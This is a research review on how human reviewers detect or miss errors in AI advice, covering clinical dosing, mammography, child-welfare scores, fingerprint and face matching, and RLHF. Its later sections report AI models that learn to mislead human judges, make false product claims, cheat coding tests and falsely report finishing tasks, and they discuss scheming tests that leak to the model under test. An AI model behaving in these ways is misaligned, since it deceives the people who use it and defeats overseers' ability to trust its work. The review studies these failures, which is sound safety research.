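Festor and colleagues warn that their extreme doses may have inflated the catch rate, because they designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time.

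### False alarms on mammograms

In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists were the second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that either another radiologist or a commercial AI program had drawn around suspicious areas, and could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the program.

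Two radiologists later checked what the program had marked. They found only normal tissue in 23 of its 304 false alarms (8%). The other boxes contained something visible that turned out to be harmless, so very few of the false alarms were nonsensical.

The second readers dismissed 63% of the false alarms (29 of 46) when the box contained macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless. They dismissed 46% (81 of 177) when it contained microcalcifications, tiny specks that are sometimes an early sign of cancer, and only 21% (9 of 42) when it contained benign masses.

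This doesn't necessarily mean that the readers were bad at judging masses. The program's own record was much better for some features than for others:

| What the program marked | Boxes | Share that were cancer | False alarms that readers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications | 33 | 0% | 63% |
| Microcalcifications | 121 | 13% | 46% |
| Masses | 121 | 76% | 21% |

Three in four of the boxes around masses were correct, but none of those around macrocalcifications were. The readers got no feedback during the study, but they would have known from their training which features are more worrying. They were sensibly most sceptical where the program was least reliable, but this also meant that its mistakes about masses usually got through. The proportions would be different in ordinary screening, where the researchers assume that about six in 1,000 people screened have cancer.

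The second readers were also more critical of the program than of their colleagues. When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the program gave the opinion. This didn't make up for the program's extra false alarms, and final decisions were correct less often when the program read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

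### Small errors and large ones

Macrocalcifications and masses differ in many ways, so the mammograms can't show how much the size of an error matters. Other researchers have controlled error size directly.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. An AI system rated how suspicious each one was, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of its ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the altered rating before forming their own opinion, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they gave their own opinion first, they changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

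All the altered ratings were off by the same amount, so we need a different experiment to compare small errors with large ones. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

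The experts disagreed with 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. On a five-point scale, a four-point error turns the best mark into the worst, yet the experts let nearly half of these pass. There were only 26 planted errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the catch rate rose with the size of the error.

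Experts who let a wrong score pass did not usually adopt it. They had already given their own scores, and they revised only 21% of them after seeing a planted error. Of the revised scores, 17% moved towards the planted one. Dong and colleagues remark that experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own, but an expert who has already scored a video and disagrees with the AI has no reason to change their score. A catch rate based on stated agreement therefore makes the experts look more easily misled than they were.

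The researchers also left out planted errors that people could recognise only with outside knowledge, which probably raised the catch rate. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI pointed out the video's mistake, but the experts would have had the same trouble with a similar mistake by the AI.

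### Harmful advice in consultations

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians in Kenya acted on more than half of the potentially harmful recommendations they received from a language model. Of the 115, they adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. They took up only 22% of the advice that would have made their own plans safer.

Measured adoption was higher for harmful advice than for helpful advice, but the way the panel measured it could explain part of the gap. The panel counted harmful advice as adopted if it appeared in the final notes. Some of that advice endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes and would stay there if the clinician did nothing. Helpful advice usually required a change, and in 62% of consultations clinicians made no changes in response to the system.

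To count the errors that advice caused, we need to know what clinicians would have done without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides this comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in 120 of the 260 consultations the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

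The doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong leading suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the experiment doesn't establish that the wrong suggestions misled anyone. Even if the difference is real, doctors would have made most of these mistakes without seeing the suggestion.

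The doctors and the assistant probably made the same mistakes so often because they had the same information. The assistant's only input was the consultation, so if the doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, the assistant had no information about it either. The researchers had also deliberately chosen difficult cases.

Many studies, including the one in Kenya, have no such comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some of those matches may be errors the trainees would have made anyway, since the Madrid doctors gave the wrong suggested answer in 40% of cases where they hadn't seen the suggestion.

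Wrong advice can lead experts to make worse choices than they would with no advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.299 when a machine-learning system recommended a poor choice. With good recommendations they averaged 0.384, which was not significantly better than with no advice.

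In one case, the poor choice was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Venlafaxine is a common antidepressant, so the recommendation would look normal to anyone who didn't consider the patient's heart disease.

### Errors of omission

A reviewer can examine a wrong dose or diagnosis, but if an AI system misses a cancer, nothing on the screen could strike the reviewer as odd.

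AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. On 14 mammograms where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the median share readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

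Readers did worse when the tool missed something, but not when it raised a false alarm. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly found something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool, even though it put three marks on the image. One explanation is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. The three marks scored 35, 35 and 10.

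The second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues were also somewhat worse at correcting omissions than false alarms. For human and AI first readers combined, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). There were too few missed cancers to be sure the difference is real.

### Faulty scores on a child welfare hotline

Experts can catch an error that looks reasonable if they have other evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses official records to predict how likely a child is to come to the welfare system's attention again or to be placed outside the home. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20. The tool flags a case if the predicted risk of placement is high enough. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close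 a flagged case without an investigation.

The county later discovered that a software fault had sometimes given the tool zeros instead of the correct information about a family, so some of its scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have produced.

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Cases that should have had a flag went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

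They were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that should not have been flagged. Below the highest range of scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

A score of 12 does not look wrong in itself, so workers could not have caught these errors from the number alone. But they had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which still contained the information the tool had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Even so, they don't seem to have realized that the tool had a fault.

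In this study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, which doesn't necessarily make it wrong about the child. However, the investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons for their decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

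The workers may have resisted low scores more than high ones because ignoring a child in danger can be far worse than putting a family through an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount ones that were mistakenly harsh. In both settings, the direction of the error mattered as well as its size.

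### Comparing the catch rates

Sensitivity (d′) gives a fairer comparison than the catch rate, because it allows for how readily people reject advice in general. The intensive care doctors accepted 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones, which gives

d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.17) ≈ 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.5.

The video experts accepted 90% of the sound scores and 56% of the planted errors, so

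d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.56) ≈ 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.1.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged an AI's advice on 21 short written cases. The advice was wrong in 11 of them. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right. They still accepted half of its wrong recommendations, although they said they trusted those less than the right ones.

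The table also gives the criterion (c), which is positive if people leaned towards rejecting advice and negative if they leaned towards accepting it.

| Reviewers and errors | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care doctors, extreme doses | 83% | 29% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Video experts, four-point errors | 55% | 10% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Video experts, three-point errors | 41% | 10% | 1.1 | −0.8 |
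| Video experts, two-point errors | 29% | 10% | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

By this measure, the video experts recognised four-point errors nearly as well as the doctors recognised extreme doses. The main difference was that the doctors leaned towards rejecting advice and the video experts towards accepting it. If the video experts had leaned the same way as the doctors, they would have caught about 82% of the four-point errors but also rejected about 31% of the sound scores.

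The comparison between studies is rough, partly because they measured rejection differently. The doctors said whether they would stop a dose, while the video experts rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as catching the error. A different cutoff would have changed both rates. Dong and colleagues also found that a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a sound score 77% of the time, a figure that doesn't depend on the cutoff. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, close to the first estimate.

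There is also no agreed best dose for a patient with sepsis, so some doctors who stopped a safe dose may have had good reasons. If so, the 29% overstates their mistakes and the d′ of 1.5 is too low. In the written cases, the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which could have affected both rates. The samples were also small. By chance alone, the doctors' true d′ could be between about 1.1 and 1.9, which overlaps with the video experts' figures.

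The rise from 0.7 to 1.4 among the video experts is more reliable because the same people judged errors of different sizes on the same scale.

### Experience

Experience made little difference to whether doctors recognised an extreme dose. Festor and colleagues found that doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and more senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion much more often, 70% of the time compared with 28% for the seniors. The juniors stopped the dose or asked for a second opinion in 94% of the unsafe cases, and the seniors did so in 91%.

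Experience seems to help more with subtler errors. In the Milan experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings they saw before forming their own opinion, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. However, each group had only two radiologists.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was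 wrong.

Wrong advice might mislead experienced people less because they are better at telling good advice from bad, or because they take less notice of machines. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. But the radiographers also trusted the AI less, which could explain the difference.

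An experiment on diagnosing ear infections offers better evidence that experience improves judgement. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports two ratios for medical students and for doctors with different amounts of experience. The first is above 1 if the AI tends to mislead people into a wrong diagnosis. It fell from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. The second is above 1 if people tend to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI could have corrected it. This ratio also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68, though it should have been higher for the experienced doctors if they had been ignoring the AI.

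Knowing about machine learning is a different kind of expertise, and it may make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended antidepressant 34% of the time, compared with only 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. Two-thirds of the recommendations were good, and clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to make slightly less accurate choices (a correlation of −0.19).

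### Plausible errors and dangerous ones

None of these studies cleanly separates how plausible an error looks from how much harm it could do. An extreme dose of a vasopressor looks wrong and could kill the patient. The intensive care doctors may have stopped such doses because the errors were easy to recognise, because they were being careful with a dangerous drug, or both. Similarly, a four-point error in a teaching video's score is more obvious and more serious than a two-point error.

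With mammograms, though, wrongly dismissing the program's recommendation may be more dangerous than wrongly accepting it. A radiologist who dismisses a box around a mass could miss a cancer, while wrongly accepting the box only sends a healthy woman for more tests. The second readers may therefore have doubted many of the boxes around benign masses but accepted them to be safe. In that case, the 21% catch rate reflects their caution more than how convincing the program's errors were.

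An experiment could separate the effects of absurdity and danger by giving the same doctors four kinds of wrong advice. A tenfold overdose is absurd and dangerous, while reading "fair general condition" as a surgical history is absurd but usually harmless. A standard dose is plausible but could be dangerous for a patient whose kidney failure appears only once in the notes, and an antibiotic course that is a day too long is plausible and mostly harmless. The doctors would also need to judge sound advice about equally risky treatments, because they might reject more advice of any kind when a patient's life is at stake.

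## Why do the errors that survive review tend to look plausible?

Most errors that survive review look plausible because reviewers have already removed many of the implausible ones. Some systems also produce unusually convincing errors, either because their developers trained them to win people's approval or because they search large databases for the closest match.

### Review as a filter

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 errors, 50 absurd and 50 plausible, and reviewers catch 90% of the absurd ones and 40% of the plausible ones. Five absurd errors and 30 plausible ones get through, so 86% of the surviving errors are plausible, compared with half of the original errors.

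In general, review multiplies the ratio of plausible to absurd errors by

(1 − catch rate for plausible errors) / (1 − catch rate for absurd errors).

In this example that is 0.6 / 0.1, so a one to one ratio of plausible to nonsensical errors becomes six to one. If a second reviewer with the same catch rates checked the work independently, the ratio would rise to 36 to one and surviving errors would fall from 35 to about 18. In practice the second reviewer would probably catch fewer, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

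By contrast, 45 of the 65 errors that reviewers catch are absurd. A manager who reads only the record of corrections might conclude that the system mostly makes silly mistakes and that reviewers catch them.

Now suppose the developer improves the system so that it makes only ten absurd errors, but just as many plausible ones as before.

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd errors made | 50 | 10 |
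| Plausible errors made | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 65 | 29 |
| Errors that get through | 35 | 31 |
| Overall catch rate | 65% | 48% |
| Plausible share of surviving errors | 86% | 97% |

The reviewers are as good as before, but they catch a smaller share of errors overall because the easy ones are gone. The system makes 40% fewer errors, but only 11% fewer get past review.

A small loss of attention could cancel that gain. If the catch rate for plausible errors fell from 40% to 32%, 35 errors would get through again. This could easily happen, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, cite laboratory studies of photo identity checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatched photos when only 10% were mismatched.

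### Training on human approval

Training can also affect which errors a system makes, before reviewers filter any out. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a sample of the model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If the judges tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the language model may learn to produce more answers of that kind.

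*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote programs to solve assigned problems. The researchers then asked people to judge work the models produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

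For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong work.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | Wrong work accepted after RLHF |
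|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments like those that had convinced earlier judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Programs that pass the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540), so they were not being lazier.

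After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to see. Before it, the reading model sometimes supported a wrong answer with nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, or its argument started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The students checking programs often looked first for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the RLHF-trained model made fewer of these. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own test cases. In one example, its program passed every test the human evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the program from the model without RLHF passed 58% of the full set.

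When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

However, the reading experiments had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning of it, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time by the end.

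Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer language model and gave both models the full passage. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They report that the original paper's first author defended not showing the full passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either, but they reply that those judges had other help. They also found that the original programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

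Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's errors would have been. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

The two sets of results suggest that the effect of training on approval depends heavily on what the judge can check. When the judge can tell whether an answer is right, giving the right answer may be the easiest way for a model to win approval, but otherwise the model can gain only by seeming right. Such training would therefore produce the most convincing errors on the kinds of question where reviewers have little besides plausibility to judge by.

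A later experiment fits this explanation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that had product information while the customer could see only prices. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded it for satisfying users.

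| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature matched its information before training, but only 39% did afterwards. A customer who could see only the price would find the false claims as believable as the true ones. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between that and what the model told the customer, without making it much more confused about the facts. But another language model classified the assistant's claims,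 and the results in the table come from one small model, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

### Searching for the closest match

Fingerprint and face recognition systems can produce convincing errors without being trained on human approval. They compare an image from a crime scene or an application form with a database and list the most similar entries. A person then decides whether any of them is a true match. If the right person isn't in the database, the list contains only other people with similar prints or faces.

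The best-known example is the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI identified the print as Mayfield's and arrested him in May. About two weeks later, the Spanish police announced that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI apologised, and the case was settled for $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2 million, apology settle FBI fingerprint error case*.

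The examiner who first made the match marked seven features of the print and searched a database of more than 47 million people. The system could return 10 or 20 candidates. The examiner told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the fourth candidate seemed to match, so the examiner stopped comparing the others, as was normal practice. The examiner did not yet know the candidate's name. Two more FBI examiners agreed with the match, as did Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert.

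The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the prints were unusually similar. The first examiner had charted 15 points where the print from the bag seemed to agree with Mayfield's. Other examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. Moses said afterwards he had never seen or read of two prints from different people that shared eight such points.

The other five points had no counterpart in Daoud's fingerprint. They were blurred or ambiguous in the print from the bag, and the examiners seem to have read them into it after looking at Mayfield's clear print. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. Mayfield's print was convincing enough to change how the examiners saw the print they were checking it against. The Inspector General also found differences between the prints that should have stopped the examiners from declaring a match.

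A large database makes such coincidences much more likely. Suppose one person in ten million has a finger that resembles a particular blurred print as closely as Mayfield's did. If detectives suspect one person for other reasons and that person's print matches this well, coincidence is a poor explanation. But a search of 47 million people would, on average, turn up four or five matches this close by chance. The same resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from a search, even though the prints look just as similar to the examiner.

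Ken Smith, who investigated complaints for a fingerprint examiners' certification board, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years. All but one involved candidates from computer searches. This fits the explanation, but he didn't say what share of all identifications began with a search, so we can't tell from his figures how much riskier searches are.

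A close non-match is a fingerprint that comes from a different person but is similar enough to mislead examiners. Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reports a mandatory test in which 125 fingerprint agencies compared two such pairs. Among the agencies whose answers counted, 17 of 107 (15.9%) wrongly declared the first pair a match, and 27 of 96 (28.1%) the second. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) notes that the agencies were Chinese and that the first pair had already misled 11 of 124 examiners in one earlier study and 3 of 29 in another.

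Most candidates from a search are less likely to mislead examiners than these pairs. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's current system, which can find closer non-matches than the one in the Mayfield case. Only 0.2% of their responses to non-matching prints were false identifications, and one examiner made most of those. In another 30% of responses, examiners called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable, so some of this accuracy came from declining to decide. No two examiners made the same false identification. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's second and third examiners repeated the first examiner's error, but they knew what the first had concluded.

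### Checking faces

People do much worse with faces. White and colleagues tested passport staff in Australia on the kind of list they check at work. For each applicant, software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced one of these faces with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say there was no match.

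Passport officers who routinely did such checks were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Someone who always said there was no match would have been right 50% of the time. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often than the others, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely as the others to say there was no match. Staff who had worked at the passport office for longer did no better.

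White and colleagues think the size of the database made the task harder, because people made many more errors than in older experiments where researchers chose the lookalikes from small collections. Participants did slightly better with applicants who were not white (52.3% compared with 48.1%), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They suggest this may be because most Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer potential lookalikes for everyone else.

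A list of lookalikes can also lead people to pick someone when none of them is the right person. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a review of errors in forensic work, gives the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft in 2020 after a face recognition system picked him out. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 lay people saw a photo of a robber and three faces that a recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber, but only 24.8% of participants said so, and nearly all the others picked one of the faces.

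The researchers also gave each face a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber than the face with the lowest (4.2 compared with 3.2 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more likely to pick it. In this experiment, the resemblance and the suggestion that the program had found a match were enough to mislead most people, whatever the score.

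### Strange errors that nobody sees

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect hidden errors to be a particular problem when AI systems do research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next, more capable AI system safe, while people review the results. They argue that even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, it could contain errors that nobody notices and persuade a developer to release a dangerous system.

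Much of this research involves questions on which human judgement is unreliable, such as what a test on a weak system shows about a stronger one. In many sciences, later experiments expose such misjudgements. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "ether" after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Researchers studying a dangerous AI system might discover their mistake through a disaster.

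Bowkis and colleagues also worry that errors will be correlated. Suppose ten papers conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, it is almost impossible for all ten to be wrong. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. Agents that share the same training are more likely to share such assumptions, and reviewers may not notice them.

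Some researchers make two claims about AI errors that seem to conflict. They argue that training on human approval will concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, an effect they call "optimisation pressure". They also expect agents to make "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human errors. An error as strange as reading "fair general condition" as a surgical history should be easy to catch, so it isn't obvious how errors could be both alien and hard to spot.

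In one example, an agent writes a test of whether another AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the system being tested can read the file name, it may realise that this is a test and behave well. A human researcher is unlikely to give the test away like this. But a reviewer who looks only at the results will see the same good behaviour that a sound test of a safe system would show.

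The mistake is easy to understand once somebody points it out. Other leaks would be harder to find, even for a reviewer looking for them. Language models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues, so a system might recognise a test from its style.

Both claims can be true, because whether a person would make an error is a separate question from whether a reviewer would notice it.

| | The reviewer is likely to see it | The reviewer is likely to miss it |
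|---|---|---|
| A person might make it | A doctor new to Nairobi worries about an oxygen reading that is normal there | A doctor prescribes the wrong antibiotic |
| A person is unlikely to make it | A system reads "fair general condition" as a surgical history | An agent reveals a test through its file name |

Review removes errors mainly from the left-hand column, so the alien errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers can't see. Training on approval may also encourage these errors, because it doesn't penalize an error that nobody notices and may reward one that makes the work look better. If reviewers prefer clear, reassuring results, an agent could learn to write leaky tests without anyone intending it.

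Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about future research, and they say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. They also suggest that AI research might contain more errors after review than human research does, because agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Concentration alone would not have this effect, since the improved system's surviving errors in the filtering example were more plausible but also slightly fewer.

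One proposal is to ask AI agents to hide errors in a set of research papers, to find out which kinds people miss. But deliberate errors may differ from accidental ones. Wen and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it was little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

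## Do explanations and fluent reasoning help reviewers tell good advice from bad?

Explanations help when they show reviewers something they can check, such as a bad reason or a contradiction. But many explanations don't do this, and a fluent or confident one can make a wrong recommendation look carefully considered. Reviewers also overlook many flaws in the explanations they read, especially missing steps.

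### A bad reason for a reasonable answer

An explanation is most useful when the answer looks fine but the reason for it doesn't. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

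The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but in the other two the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the background.

The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method the researchers had developed. LIME alters an input many times, records how the classifier's answer changes and highlights the parts that mattered most. Afterwards, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

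No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The flaw was also easier to spot because snow obviously has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf. If LIME had highlighted the ears, the students would have had little reason to object, even if the classifier was using the ears badly.

In another experiment, explanations were a better guide than test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied partly on clues such as authors' names. The researchers removed many of these clues before training the second. The first classifier scored 94% and the second 89% on posts from the same collection, but they scored 57% and 69% on text from other websites. People with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better classifier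 after seeing which words each one relied on.

An explanation can also be wrong about the system it describes. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that LIME can hide part of a picture by filling it with that part's average colour. A patch of snow then turns off-white and still looks like snow, so the classifier may hardly react. The explanation can change if LIME uses black instead, so *LIMEtree* questions how important the snow was in the husky picture. Ribeiro and colleagues knew from the 60 other photographs that their classifier relied on snow, but reviewers rarely have such a check.

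### Whether reviewers use explanations

The intensive care doctors who stopped 83% of the extreme doses had four explanations on the screen with each recommendation. Festor and colleagues based them on the types of explanation used in real systems. The explanations covered how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the patient's risk of dying, which patient data mattered most, and which past cases had most influenced the AI.

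Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. On average, their gaze settled on the AI's screen 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the researchers warn that they had too few doctors to rule out a real one. The doctors also didn't go back to the patient data more often when the recommendation was unsafe.

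The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so the ratings are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

The reviewers may not have needed the explanations, because the dose itself looked wrong. An explanation could matter more when a wrong dose looks normal, but this experiment didn't test that.

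Another approach uses the explanation to send reviewers back to the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Everyone received AI advice, which was wrong for six X-rays. Half of them could also open a card that listed where to look on the X-ray and which signs to look for, but gave no diagnosis.

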